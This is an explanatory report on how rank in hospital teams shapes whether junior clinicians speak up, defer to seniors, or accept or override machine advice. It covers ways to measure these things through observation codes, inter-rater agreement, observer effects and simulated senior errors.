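# Hierarchy in clinical teams and the decision to follow or override machine advice

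## Clinical rank, machine advice and the decision to override

Hospital clinicians work in ranks. A doctor in training answers to a fully qualified specialist, a nurse carries out or questions a doctor's orders, and rank determines whose decision stands when they disagree. Software now adds another opinion, for example by marking suspicious areas on scans or warning that a patient is getting worse. *Machine advice* is a diagnosis, dose, risk score or flag that software gives to a clinician who still makes the decision. A junior doctor may have a view of the patient, know what the senior doctor thinks and see the software's recommendation before writing an order. These three opinions often agree, so it takes care to work out which one prevailed and why.

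### Who decides, and who answers for the result

British and American hospitals use different names for roughly the same ladder.

| United Kingdom | United States | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation doctor (first two years after medical school) | Intern, or first-year resident | Examines patients, writes routine orders, takes harder decisions upward |
| Specialty registrar | Senior resident or fellow | Runs much of the daily and night work, supervises newer doctors, calls the senior about major decisions |
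| Consultant | Attending physician | Makes or approves the final medical decision |
| Nurse | Nurse | Watches the patient, gives treatment, raises concerns, decides some matters within set limits |

A *senior* is a consultant or attending, and a *junior* is a doctor in training. The word "resident" can mislead British readers because, since 2024, it has been the official UK term for doctors below consultant level, including registrars with many years of practice.

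The senior clinician carries most of the responsibility, but not all of it. According to *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), every admitted patient in England and Wales has a named "responsible" consultant, while junior colleagues keep a share of the liability that fits their role.

*Tipping the balance*, a systematic review of antibiotic prescribing in surgery, describes teams in which the consultant's preference, rather than the guideline, determines the prescription. Juniors check their decisions with the senior team, and ward rounds leave little room for anyone else's input. Like an algorithm's recommendation, a guideline comes from outside the team. If consultants' habits can displace the guideline, they can presumably displace the algorithm's recommendation too, before any junior has considered it.

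One nurse in *What Is Teamwork?*, a study of a neonatal resuscitation team, said "it's ultimately not up to me what we decided to do". The nurse still expected to offer opinions and advocate for the patient, and thought some hierarchy was necessary because each role carries a different responsibility.

### The authority gradient

The difference in power between members of a team is its *authority gradient*. The gradient is steep when juniors find it hard to question seniors. In *Axing the totem pole*, the consultant anaesthetist Moneypenny (2013) stresses that the perceived gradient is what matters. A consultant may hold great formal authority over a trainee and still be easy to contradict because of how the two have worked together. Seniors often perceive a gentler gradient than juniors do. Moneypenny cites a 2011 American study in which all the senior surgeons believed that juniors could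 question their decisions but only 55 per cent of the juniors agreed, so a survey of seniors alone would have missed the problem.

The term comes from aviation. In 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on the runway, and 583 people died in the collision. *Crew resource management in the ICU* attributes the disaster partly to muddled radio communication and a steep gradient in the KLM cockpit, which kept the crew from challenging the captain. According to *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, the first officer doubted that the aircraft had clearance, and the flight engineer raised a question but then backed down. That paper likens both men to hospital staff, comparing the first officer to a resident who hesitates to challenge an attending.

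Accounts differ on which crash prompted Crew Resource Management, the aviation industry's training programme in communication and teamwork, which grew out of a NASA-sponsored workshop in 1979. Rogers (2024), in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*, credits a later one, at Portland in 1978, when a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and ten people died. The cockpit recordings suggested that the captain did not accept his crew's input and that the crew did not press it.

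Medicine took up the idea twenty years later. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* traces this to *To Err Is Human*, the 1999 report in which the US Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The Institute called for a working culture in which people communicate freely regardless of the authority gradient.

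Moneypenny shows why with the case of a child who came to an emergency department with chickenpox. A doctor suspected a life-threatening complication and told a senior colleague, who said to send the child home. The child died that night of a deep-tissue streptococcal infection.

In that case the junior at least spoke. Srivastava (2013), in *Speaking up*, describes two physicians whose silence would have looked like full agreement to an observer in the room. After the patient died, they discovered that each had doubted his fitness for surgery and neither had mentioned it.

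A flat team is not ideal either. At the Scottish Clinical Simulation Centre, which Moneypenny directed, the teams that performed poorly often lacked a leader because participants with similar levels of training had not established an authority gradient.

### Why a junior yields

*Deference* is giving up or withholding one's own judgement in favour of someone else's. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have distinguished two reasons for it. A person may yield because the other seems more likely to be right (*informational influence*) or because disagreement carries a social penalty (*normative influence*).

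In a hospital, the social consequences of contradicting a senior doctor can be concrete. Morgan and colleagues point out that senior doctors assess juniors and so affect their progress through training; new British doctors must collect recorded feedback from supervisors who have watched them work. An attending whom a resident contradicts may later write that resident's assessment.

Another of Moneypenny's cases is an unusually clear example of the normative kind, because the junior doctor complied without being persuaded. A senior pressed him to inject vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, into a patient's spinal canal. He objected, then gave the injection against his better judgement, and the 18-year-old patient died.

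Researchers can try to separate the two influences by asking for a private answer. Suppose a resident first thinks a patient needs treatment, hears the attending say otherwise, and then agrees aloud. If the resident's confidential answer has also changed, the resident probably took the attending's opinion as information. If only the spoken answer has changed, the resident agreed to avoid the social cost of disagreeing. The test is imperfect, since a resident may doubt that the answer is really confidential, and both influences are often present in real cases.

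Yielding can also be the right thing to do. Take a decision with two options, treat or do not treat, and suppose that the resident is right in 80 per cent of such cases and the attending in 90 per cent, with errors that are independent of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- attending right, resident wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 18 per cent of cases;
- resident right, attending wrong: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8 per cent of cases.

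So the attending is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. A resident with nothing else to go on does better by following the attending every time, and is justified in trusting the attending's greater skill. But the resident then gives up the right answer in the other 8 cases. Researchers therefore cannot judge whether juniors follow seniors too much from how often they do so alone. They also need to know who was right, and whether the junior had grounds for confidence in that case.

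### Three kinds of machine advice

Morgan and colleagues list image classification, diagnostic support and risk prediction among the clinical uses of AI. The advice clinicians see on screen varies more than this list suggests, and what counts as following it depends on its form.

Image-reading software, for example, scores regions of a scan for signs of disease and marks those above a threshold. A radiologist who reports a marked spot as suspicious has accepted the software's advice. A scan without marks is also advice, because the radiologist may take it as reassurance.

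Dosing software calculates a recommended dose from data such as the patient's weight, kidney function and earlier blood results. Because the dose is a number, the prescriber can follow the recommendation partly. For example, a doctor who meant to give 1,500 milligrams might see a recommendation of 1,000 and order 1,250.

A deterioration alert combines vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score and sounds when the score crosses a threshold. It usually signals that a patient needs attention without specifying a treatment. The person who receives it may not have the authority to act on it fully. A nurse who believes the alert may have to persuade a doctor, and then faces the same authority gradient as when raising any other concern.

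*Acceptance* means deciding as the machine advised, and *override* means deciding otherwise after seeing its advice. Both terms describe the decision, whatever the motive. A doctor who had already settled on a treatment and then sees the machine recommend it has accepted the advice, even though it didn't influence the decision. A doctor who never opened the alert has not overridden the advice. When the advice is a dose, a study has to define in advance how much the doctor's dose must differ from it to count as an override.

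Machine advice may also come with less explanation than a colleague's. Seniors question juniors closely, and Morgan and colleagues treat the junior's ability to give reasons and admit uncertainty as part of how clinical oversight works. Software may offer only a score or a highlighted region. Morgan and colleagues also warn that a recommendation can close off options too early if staff defer to it.

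### One patient, three opinions

In a hypothetical case, a resident on night duty must decide whether to start antibiotics for a patient with a fever and falling blood pressure. The resident writes down a first view, then gets the attending's opinion by telephone and a recommendation from a program on the ward computer. Each of the three is either "treat" or "do not treat", which makes eight combinations. The resident then enters the order.

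| Resident's first view | Attending | Machine | What a change of mind would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Treat | Treat | No one to follow away from the first view |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | Do not treat | No one to follow away from the first view |
| Treat | Treat | Do not treat | The resident followed the machine |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | Treat | The resident followed the machine |
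| Treat | Do not treat | Treat | The resident followed the attending |
| Do not treat | Treat | Do not treat | The resident followed the attending |
| Treat | Do not treat | Do not treat | The resident yielded, to one or both |
| Do not treat | Treat | Treat | The resident yielded, to one or both |

When all three agree, the order matches everyone's opinion, so it doesn't show whom the resident follows. A hospital could report that its residents accept machine advice 90 per cent of the time and still know very little about whom they follow, if nobody disagreed in most of those cases.

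When the resident's view differs from both the attending's and the machine's advice, a change of mind shows deference but not to whom. The informative cases are the four in which the attending and the machine differ, because the resident then agrees with one of them. Researchers can compare how often residents who agree with the machine switch to the attending's view with how often residents who agree with the attending switch to the machine's advice.

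All this depends on a record of the resident's initial view. Suppose the attending advises against treatment, the machine's recommendation is to treat, and the resident treats. Without a note of what the resident first intended, nobody can tell whether the resident followed the machine or meant to treat all along. Routine records seldom contain such a note.

Informative cases are also scarce. Suppose the resident is still 80 per cent accurate, the attending and the machine are each 90 per cent accurate, and their errors are again independent. All three would agree on 130 of 200 patients. The resident would disagree with both the attending and the machine on 34. The resident and the machine would disagree with the attending on 18, and the resident and the attending would disagree with the machine on another 18. In practice, people and programs tend to get the same difficult patients wrong,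 which would make disagreements even rarer.

The comparison between those two groups of 18 is useful because the attending and the machine are equally accurate. If residents know this and still defer to the attending far more often, they cannot be doing so because the attending is more skilled.

### How good the advice has become

The assumption that a machine might match an attending is now reasonable. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, alongside a paper in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), an "orchestrator" runs a simulated panel of clinical experts and uses it to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise the working diagnosis.

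The test imitates that process. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the work, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model holds the case file and gives out information only when asked, and the doctor or program being tested decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

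MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of those cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. The 2025 paper had claimed a fourfold advantage over experienced physicians, but the advantage over physicians who can look things up is a little more than twofold. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

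These were simulations in which physicians worked alone, without specialist teams, and they measured diagnosis, not patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a separate *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

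The better the machine's advice, the less likely an override is to be correct. When the resident from the earlier example, who is right 80 per cent of the time, disagrees with a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, the resident is right in 63 per cent of cases and does well to hold firm. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the resident is wrong in 69 per cent of disagreements, and each override in those cases discards a correct answer.

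Based on the emergency scores, the machine would be wrong in 20 of 100 such cases. If its errors and the physicians' were independent, it would be right where the physician was wrong in about 42 cases, and the physician would be right where it was wrong in about 9. A physician who overrode the machine at every disagreement would get those 9 cases right but the 42 wrong, while one who never overrode it would get the 9 wrong. The physicians in the study did not see the machine's answer, so their scores do not show in how many of those 9 cases they would have kept their own.

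## Recording how ranks treat each other in working teams

The physicians in Microsoft's study worked alone, so they had nobody to defer to. Most researchers who study how ranks treat each other at work ask the staff rather than watch them. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, reviewed 76 quantitative studies with 122,009 participants. They found that the studies relied heavily on self-reports, mostly from surveys at a single point in time, and had no agreed way of measuring voice or silence.

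### What staff report about themselves

*Speaking up* means voicing a concern, question or correction to someone, usually of higher rank. Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*, surveyed 1,800 interns and residents at six American academic medical centres, and 47 per cent replied. Of 837 respondents, 410 had seen a traditional safety threat, and 71 per cent of those said they had spoken up about it. More respondents (628) had seen unprofessional behaviour, but only 46 per cent of those said they had spoken up about it.

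The residents also read two cases and said how likely they were to challenge an attending. Among the 251 who saw a high potential for harm, 71 per cent said they would speak up about the traditional threat and 20 per cent about the unprofessional conduct.

Answers like these help show what residents find difficult. For example, 58 per cent of them said fear of conflict was a barrier to raising unprofessional behaviour. The answers are a weaker measure of how residents behave. The percentages count residents, not incidents, so the 71 per cent could include a resident who spoke up once and kept quiet nine times. Residents also can't report a threat they failed to notice, and those with the most to be embarrassed about may be among the 53 per cent who never replied.

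Results from written cases also depend on the case chosen. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of oncology staff, the share who said they would speak up ranged from 45 to 96 per cent, depending on the type of error and the circumstances. Scores on rating scales tend to bunch near the top, which makes it hard to tell a good team from a very good one. Operating-room staff in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* rated their ease of speaking up between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7 on average.

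Researchers can sometimes compare the official account with what happened. For *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback* (2024), Surendran, Bonaconsa and colleagues watched ten operations at a hospital in south India. The teams referred to the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in three of them, a finding that did not match the reported compliance data. Staff were surprised when the researchers showed them the results.

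### Getting permission and choosing cases

The most fully documented attempt to observe how ranks interact in clinical teams comes from Emory University in Atlanta. In *An Ethogram to Quantify Operating Room Behavior*, Jones, Jennings and colleagues (2016) used a method from ethology, the biological study of behaviour in natural settings. One of them, the primatologist Frans de Waal, had catalogued the behaviour of chimpanzees and bonobos. The team wanted to record, without interpretation, what surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists did. Video would have been ideal, but hospitals often forbid it to protect patients' privacy.

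Senior management at three hospitals supported the project, and the ethics board exempted it from full review. The researchers still asked every team member for verbal assent just before each operation. If anyone refused, the observer left for the rest of that procedure. Teams refused 2 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have used different consent rules. A Swiss team let staff opt out at any time. A Toronto team collected signed consent and kept anyone who withheld it out of the field notes. Surendran and colleagues obtained consent from the chief surgeon, the head of anaesthesia and the nurse in charge before asking the rest of the staff. Each rule affects who ends up in the data. One refusal removes a whole operation under the Emory rule, but only that person's part in each conversation under the Toronto rule. A junior nurse whose chief has already agreed may also find it awkward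 to refuse, so the authority gradient under study can influence who consents.

The Emory observers picked operations by type and by attending surgeon, aiming for the widest variety. They watched 121 attendings one to four times each, with at least a week between observations of the same surgeon. This guards against a few unusual surgeons dominating the results, but one to four operations are too few to show much about how a particular surgeon's behaviour changes from day to day. The observers could not choose the other staff because they had no access to the rotas.

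Recording ran from the first incision until staff removed the surgical drapes, after which too many new people came in to keep track of.

### An ethogram for the operating room

An *ethogram* is a list of defined, observable behaviours that observers use to record who did what to whom. To build the study's ethogram, the lead observer, who had never worked in an operating room, spent a month writing down every kind of social behaviour she saw until nothing new turned up. An anaesthesiologist and a former operating-room nurse helped revise the list. The final version has 28 behaviours in 10 categories, and within each category a higher number means greater intensity.

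| Category | Codes | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | c1–c4 | Interrupting, ignoring, being curt | Storming out, refusing to work with someone |
| Submissive | r1–r3 | Not reacting, falling silent | Cowering, moving away |
| Protesting | p1–p2 | Rolling one's eyes behind someone's back, stating disagreement | Openly gesturing, disagreeing in a raised voice |
| Playful | w1–w2 | Joking | Singing, dancing |
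| Mudslinging | m1–m3 | Running down an absent outsider | Running down a team member who is in the room |
| Friendly | f1–f3 | Pleasantries | A hug or a pat on the back |
| Supportive | t1–t3 | Roll call | Praising the team |
| Disintegrating | d1–d2 | Talking about quitting | Quitting, calling in a supervisor |
| Courtship | x1–x3 | Flirting | Prolonged touching |
| Reaction to courtship | y1–y3 | Accepting | Rejecting |

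Each entry records who acted, what they did and who was on the receiving end. Capital letters stand for people. S1 is the attending surgeon, S2 any other surgeon or trainee at the table, N a circulating nurse (who works outside the sterile area), A anyone from anaesthesia, and B the scrub nurse or technician who hands over the instruments. "S1 c3 B1" means that the attending surgeon cursed at the scrub nurse. The observer types each entry into a tablet, and the software adds the time.

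Applying the list takes some judgement. Betuel's *Operating Room "Spies" Reveal How Surgeons Wield Power, Rank, and Gender* retells an incident from the Emory study in which a team thought it had lost a needle. The attending surgeon shouted for answers, and the circulating nurse blamed a scrub technician who wasn't in the room. The shouting is a c3. Betuel suggests m1 for the blame, but m1 is for absent outsiders, and m2 is for absent team members. Someone has to decide, preferably before the observations begin, whether a technician who has left the room still belongs to the team.

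### Deciding what to write down

The Emory observers combined two sampling rules. Under *all-occurrence sampling*, they recorded every listed behaviour they saw, which suits short events such as a joke or an insult. Under *scan sampling*, they noted the state of the room at fixed intervals, entering one letter for the atmosphere every ten minutes: "u" for neutral, "o" for lively or rowdy, and "g" for tense.

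A three-minute rule kept observers from recording a single quarrel many times. If a surgeon swears at a resident at 8:03:09 and again, with the same intensity, at 8:04:58, the observer records only the first instance. If the surgeon swears again at 8:06:09 or later, at least three minutes after the first instance, it counts as a new event.

When several things happened at once, observers gave priority to the one with the greatest social impact, so an argument about equipment came before a chat about the weekend. When they could not tell what a behaviour meant, for example because a mask muffled the voice, they left it out.

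These rules suit a study of conflict and cooperation, but they could bias a study of deference. A junior who doubts a senior's decision may mumble, or ask the same question twice within a minute. Under the Emory rules, observers don't record the repetition, give priority to a louder exchange elsewhere, and may leave the mumble unrecorded. The missing events would then come disproportionately from the people with the least power.

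The role codes also limit any analysis by rank. Code S2 covers fellows, residents, physician assistants and medical students, and code A covers both senior anaesthesiologists and the staff they supervise. Nobody could use these codes to test whether residents defer more than fellows do.

### Checking that two observers agree

Before trusting the record, researchers need to know whether another trained observer would have recorded the same thing. The two Emory observers watched 537 minutes of surgery together from different angles. They didn't speak or look at each other, and they hid their tablets inside large binders. On the 483 interactions that both recorded, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.89 for who acted and 0.81 for what that person did.

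*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two observers who both write "nothing happened" most of the time will often agree even if neither is paying attention.

Suppose two observers each classify the same 100 remarks by residents as a challenge to the attending or not.

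| | B: challenge | B: no challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: challenge** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A: no challenge** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 70 = 90 remarks, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them uses "challenge" for 25 per cent of remarks. If they did so at random, both would write "challenge" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both would write "no challenge" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.625. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

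κ = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.275 / 0.375 ≈ 0.73

Kappa depends strongly on how common challenges are. Suppose the observers still agree on 90 remarks, but these are now 2 challenges and 88 non-challenges, and they split the other 10 evenly as before. Each observer now uses "challenge" 7 per cent of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, and kappa falls to 0.23. The observers still agree on 90 per cent of remarks, but on only 2 of the 12 that either of them coded as a challenge. A study of speaking up needs a kappa for the challenge code itself, because a good overall figure may mostly reflect agreement about jokes and pleasantries.

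Kappa also leaves out events that only one observer recorded, if researchers calculate it the way the Emory team did. Suppose two observers each record 60 interactions but have only 40 in common. They could agree perfectly on those 40 and get a kappa of 1, although each missed a third of what the other recorded. The Emory paper doesn't report how many of these events there were. A study that depends on rare or quiet events should report that number too.

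Agreement between coders also does not prove that a code measures what its name suggests. Researchers use the same statistic to measure agreement between two radiologists who read the same mammogram, and both can agree on a wrong answer.

### Which way conflict runs

The main study, *Ethological observations of social behavior in the operating room* (Jones, Jennings and colleagues, 2018), followed two years later. It recorded 6,348 social interactions and non-technical communications during 200 operations. Cooperation made up 59.0 per cent of these and conflict 2.8 per cent, or roughly 180 conflicts, which averages fewer than one per operation.

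Emory University's *Study* (2018) lists chit-chat, pleasantries, shared jokes and teaching under cooperation. Conflict included yelling, being curt or disrespectful, and jokes that only one side found funny. It also included constructive differences of opinion, so the 2.8 per cent does not measure only bad behaviour.

Most conflict ran down the hierarchy, between people several ranks apart. According to Boggs, who covered the study for Reuters Health, the attending surgeon was the most common source of conflict and the circulating nurse the most common target. Male surgeons were about twice as likely to have at least one conflict with mostly male teams as with mostly female teams.

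The direction of conflict fits a steep authority gradient, but part of the pattern may reflect how much the attending surgeon communicated. The attending was also the most common source of communication in general and of cooperation in particular, and someone who does most of the talking will probably start most of the conflicts. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attending starts 100 exchanges, of which 4 are conflicts, and a resident starts 20, of which 1 is a conflict. The attending has started four of the five conflicts, even though the resident's exchanges are slightly more likely to be conflicts (5 per cent against 4).

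An analysis of conflict by rank should report rates as well as totals, and should adjust for the number of people at each rank. An attending who is the most senior person in the room has several people below and nobody above, and so would direct most conflict downward even if they picked targets at random.

### Tense exchanges and what sets them off

The Emory data show who clashed with whom but contain less about why. Keller, Tschan and colleagues (2019), in *"Disruptive behavior" in the operating room*, looked for the causes in 137 planned abdominal operations at two Swiss university hospitals. Their observers, trained industrial psychologists, sat about a metre and a half from the table. Whenever someone spoke in an annoyed or angry tone, they noted who had spoken, to whom, and what was happening. Two researchers later sorted these descriptions by trigger. Kappa was above 0.70 for every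 observational code.

They recorded 340 tense episodes, about one for every 105 minutes of surgery. The main surgeon started 306 of them, the second surgeon 24, scrub technicians five, circulating nurses two and residents one. More than half of the operations had none.

Differences between surgeons explained 24 per cent of the variation in the number of tense episodes, although difficult surgeons are the usual explanation for such figures. Keller and colleagues could test this because they had watched some surgeons as many as 17 times. The other 76 per cent lay between operations by the same surgeon. The team attributes it to the situation, but it also includes chance and observer error. Still, coordination problems, such as a late instrument or a resident blocking the view, set off 72 per cent of the episodes, which supports the team's emphasis on the situation.

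None of the 340 episodes began with a disagreement about the procedure. It seems unlikely that surgical teams went through about 500 hours of surgery without disagreeing about what to do. They may have disagreed calmly, which would not have met the definition of an episode, or the juniors may have disagreed without saying so. The researchers describe the tension they could hear as probably "only the tip of the iceberg".

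A study of rank can easily lose the detail it needs if it codes targets too broadly. Surgeons were the targets of 109 episodes, but the target code did not separate main surgeons, second surgeons and residents. We therefore can't use the counts to work out how often a main surgeon snapped at a resident rather than at someone close in rank.

After each operation, team members rated how well they had worked together on a seven-point scale. The team's average rating was about a quarter of a point lower for each additional tense episode per hour. It is unclear whether tension worsened teamwork, since poor teamwork may also cause tension.

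### Silence and close listening

Event counts are poorly suited to recording silence because they require an event. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, citing earlier work, calls silence a "nonbehavior" that is hard to observe and harder to interpret. An ethnographer, who writes continuous notes on a setting instead of ticking codes, has a better chance of catching silence because the notes preserve what came before it.

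*Silence, power and communication in the operating room* (Gardezi, Lingard and colleagues, 2009) came out of an evaluation of a short team briefing at three Toronto hospitals, which was not planned as a study of silence. The researchers had field notes on just over 700 operations, and so many exchanges in the notes trailed off that they went back and sorted them. They found three forms of silence: saying nothing when the situation called for speech, not answering a direct question, and speaking so quietly that the words had little effect.

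In one example of the first form, a surgical resident asked for an electrical cutting tool on "spray mode". The nurses could not find the setting, but they examined the machine and said nothing to the surgeons until the resident had asked three times. A surgical fellow then walked over and pointed to the control. Gardezi and colleagues think the nurses may have been protecting their reputation for competence.

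An example of the second form began when a resident wondered aloud whether the nurses had a particular retractor. A nurse fetched one and offered to open it, but no one answered. The scrub nurse and a student nurse asked four more times within 15 seconds, never loudly, and the circulating nurse concluded that the surgeons wanted to ignore them. Under the Emory rules, an observer might have recorded one c1, the code for ignoring someone who is speaking. The three-minute rule would have left out the repeated asking, which is what makes the exchange informative.

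Silence can be a tactic as well as a sign of deference, and an observer who coded every silence as submission would misread the two cases that follow. In one, a nurse needed to know how to position a patient's arms, and a resident kept promising to ask the surgeon. The nurse stopped talking to him, had the surgeon paged and held the telephone to the resident's ear, getting her answer with very few words. Surgeons also used silence, for instance by not joining in when nurses called for the safety pause before the first cut.

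Such rich notes depend heavily on the observer. Four trained observers coded the notes and at least two other researchers reviewed each set, but the published analysis includes no kappa and no rate of silence per operation. The team also noticed a bias in its own notes. Observers often wrote down that a nurse had spoken quietly but seldom that a surgeon had spoken loudly, and they used the word "agitated" to describe a nurse who repeatedly asked a surgeon to change gloves.

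Recordings let researchers check impressions of how ranks treat each other. Conversation analysts transcribe talk in detail, including pauses and overlaps, and study how each remark responds to the one before it. Murtagh and Bezemer (2021), in *‘Hm no-one says anything, did you notice?’*, applied this method to audio and video of operations. Both consultants and trainees treated the lead surgeon as the authority who directs decisions. Trainees actively went along with this and rarely challenged it.

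Transcribed video comes closer to capturing deference than event counts do, because the analyst can replay the moment when a trainee could have objected. But transcription is slow, and some hospitals forbid cameras. A sociogram, a diagram with a line for each exchange between two people, is a quicker compromise. Surendran and colleagues used one to show that surgeons and anaesthetists started most exchanges, while nurses and technicians mostly responded. They also noted that the room became quieter when a senior surgeon was present. People may have been concentrating harder or being more careful about what they said.

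### What changes when someone is watching

People who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Many of the Emory staff said at first that they would be on their "best behavior". Jones and colleagues report that teams soon ignored the observers, but could not rule out an effect.

An easy way to check whether being watched changes how staff behave is to compare the beginning of each observation with the rest. In *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method*, a study in critical care, researchers expected that nervous staff would avoid socialising at first. The share of time spent socialising in the first one, five and ten minutes did not differ significantly from the share over the whole observation. The check works only if people relax as time passes, because the early and late minutes will look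 the same if they stay on their guard throughout.

A better test needs a second set of observers whom nobody suspects. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) used such a set at a hospital in Taiwan. Official observers openly watched whether staff cleaned their hands. Students on placement, mostly medical students, watched in secret, memorised what they saw and wrote it down soon afterwards. In 3,047 matched pairs of observations, staff cleaned their hands 78 per cent of the time in front of the official observers and 55 per cent in front of the students.

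The effect was nearly three times as large in nurses as in doctors. That changes the comparison between the two:

| | Openly observed | Secretly observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 points |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% | 11 points |

Nurses were well ahead of doctors in the open observations, but doctors were slightly ahead in the secret ones. The observer effect must have differed between the groups, because an equal effect would not have reversed their order.

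Staff know how to please someone observing hand cleaning because they know what they should be doing. It is harder to predict how they would try to please someone studying hierarchy. A surgeon might invite more questions than usual, and a resident might ask more or fewer. Secretly observing conversations would also raise much harder questions of consent than counting hand-washing. At a minimum, researchers can stay long enough for staff to get used to them, and can report early and late sessions separately for each rank.

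*Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions* used a single observer to tally voice and silence in team meetings, because two might have inhibited the team. The study therefore could not calculate a kappa, which measures agreement between observers, for those meetings.

### Conflict is not deference

None of the Emory categories corresponds to deference, although several come close. Submission and protest, as the categories define them, are both responses to confrontation. Falling silent after someone shouts, for example, counts as submission. The list has no obvious place for a resident calmly saying that the surgeon is about to cut the wrong vessel, and nothing is recorded if the resident thinks this but doesn't say it.

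A resident who does as the attending says may even raise the cooperation score. The code t2 covers teaching, including telling a trainee what to do to the patient. If an attending gave instructions all morning and the resident never questioned them, the record would show a long run of t2 entries and no conflict. That record could come from an excellent team or from one in which nobody will mention a mistake.

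A rise in recorded conflict can be good news. If a hospital successfully trains its juniors to speak up, observers who count differences of opinion as conflict will record more of it. David Rogers, an expert on operating-room conflict at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Boggs that the downward flow of conflict ran against the goal of a workplace where everyone feels free to speak. His worry is fair, but the direction of conflict shows what seniors say to juniors, and how much juniors hold back has to be measured separately.

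When a resident stops arguing, an observer can't tell whether the attending's reasons were convincing. Asking the resident afterwards can fill part of that gap. O’Donovan, Van Dun and McAuliffe (2020), in *Measuring psychological safety in healthcare teams*, developed a meeting observation measure to go with a survey because they doubted that existing surveys alone could explain enough about a team to improve it.

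### Adding codes for machine advice

The Emory team deliberately recorded social behaviour and left clinical recommendations aside. A study of machine advice would need new codes for what happens to a recommendation once it reaches the team. The following set is an illustration that no one has tested:

| Code | Event | Rule for the observer |
|---|---|---|
| v | Voiced | Someone tells a colleague what the software recommends |
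| q | Contested | Someone argues against the recommendation or asks what justifies it |
| l | Dropped | The team moves on to another matter without a decision on it |
| a | Adopted | The person in charge gives an order that matches it |

Each entry should also identify the source of the advice, with M for the machine and the usual letters for people. Suppose on a surgical ward round the software recommends stopping an antibiotic. The resident mentions this to the attending, which the observer enters as "S2 v(M) S1". The attending replies that the patient still looks unwell, which the observer enters as "S1 q(M) S2". The resident says no more and the round moves to the next bed, so the observer enters "S2 l(M) S1". If the resident had passed on the same advice from an anaesthetist, the first entry would have been "S2 v(A) S1". Over many rounds, researchers could compare how often attendings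 contest advice from the two sources and how soon residents let it go.

The Emory recording rules would also need changes. Every repetition should count, because asking three times is different from asking once. Quiet or unclear remarks should be given their own code instead of being left out. S2 would have to be split into separate codes for residents and fellows.

Software can log what advice it displayed, when and to whom, whereas a colleague's private doubts leave no such record. If the log shows that a resident opened a recommendation at 9:02 and the observer has not recorded a "v" by the end of the round, the resident did not mention it aloud to the team. Researchers can therefore count how often residents see advice and say nothing about it. The resident may have had a good reason, such as having already judged the recommendation wrong, so the researchers would still need to get the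 resident's first view in writing and speak to the resident privately afterwards.

In the earlier example with a fairly accurate resident, attending and machine, the resident and the machine both disagreed with the attending in 18 of 200 cases. At that rate, observers would also have to follow about 1,100 patients to see 100 such disagreements. This is one reason other researchers stage a senior's wrong order in a simulator instead of waiting for a real one.

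## Staging a senior's mistake in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can give every participant the same patient and the same wrong order. They know the order is wrong because they wrote it, and no patient is harmed if a junior carries it out. The senior who gives the order is a *confederate*, a member of the research team who plays a scripted role.

In a 2018 review of 31 operating-room studies, Pattni, Arzola and colleagues noted that researchers had only recently begun to use simulation to study challenges to authority. Francis (2025) reprints the review in full in *Sir Robert Francis’ Response to Direction 5 Questions & Associated Documentation*.

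### Building the scene

Sydor, Bould and colleagues (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested 49 anaesthesia residents at two Canadian universities. The simulated patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions in writing. During a crisis in the operation, a confederate attending told the resident to give blood anyway. The experiment illustrates most of the steps in the design:

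1. Pick an error that participants can recognise, so that silence is unlikely to come from ignorance. The residents needed no specialist knowledge to see that this patient had refused blood.
2. Write a cover story. The residents heard that the exercise was about teamwork and that the attending had just joined their university, where they could expect to work together soon. Disagreement therefore seemed to carry a real social cost.
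3. Rehearse the confederate. The same actor played the attending at both universities.
4. Script the chances to object. The senior gives the order, leaves time for a reply and has a prepared answer to each likely objection.
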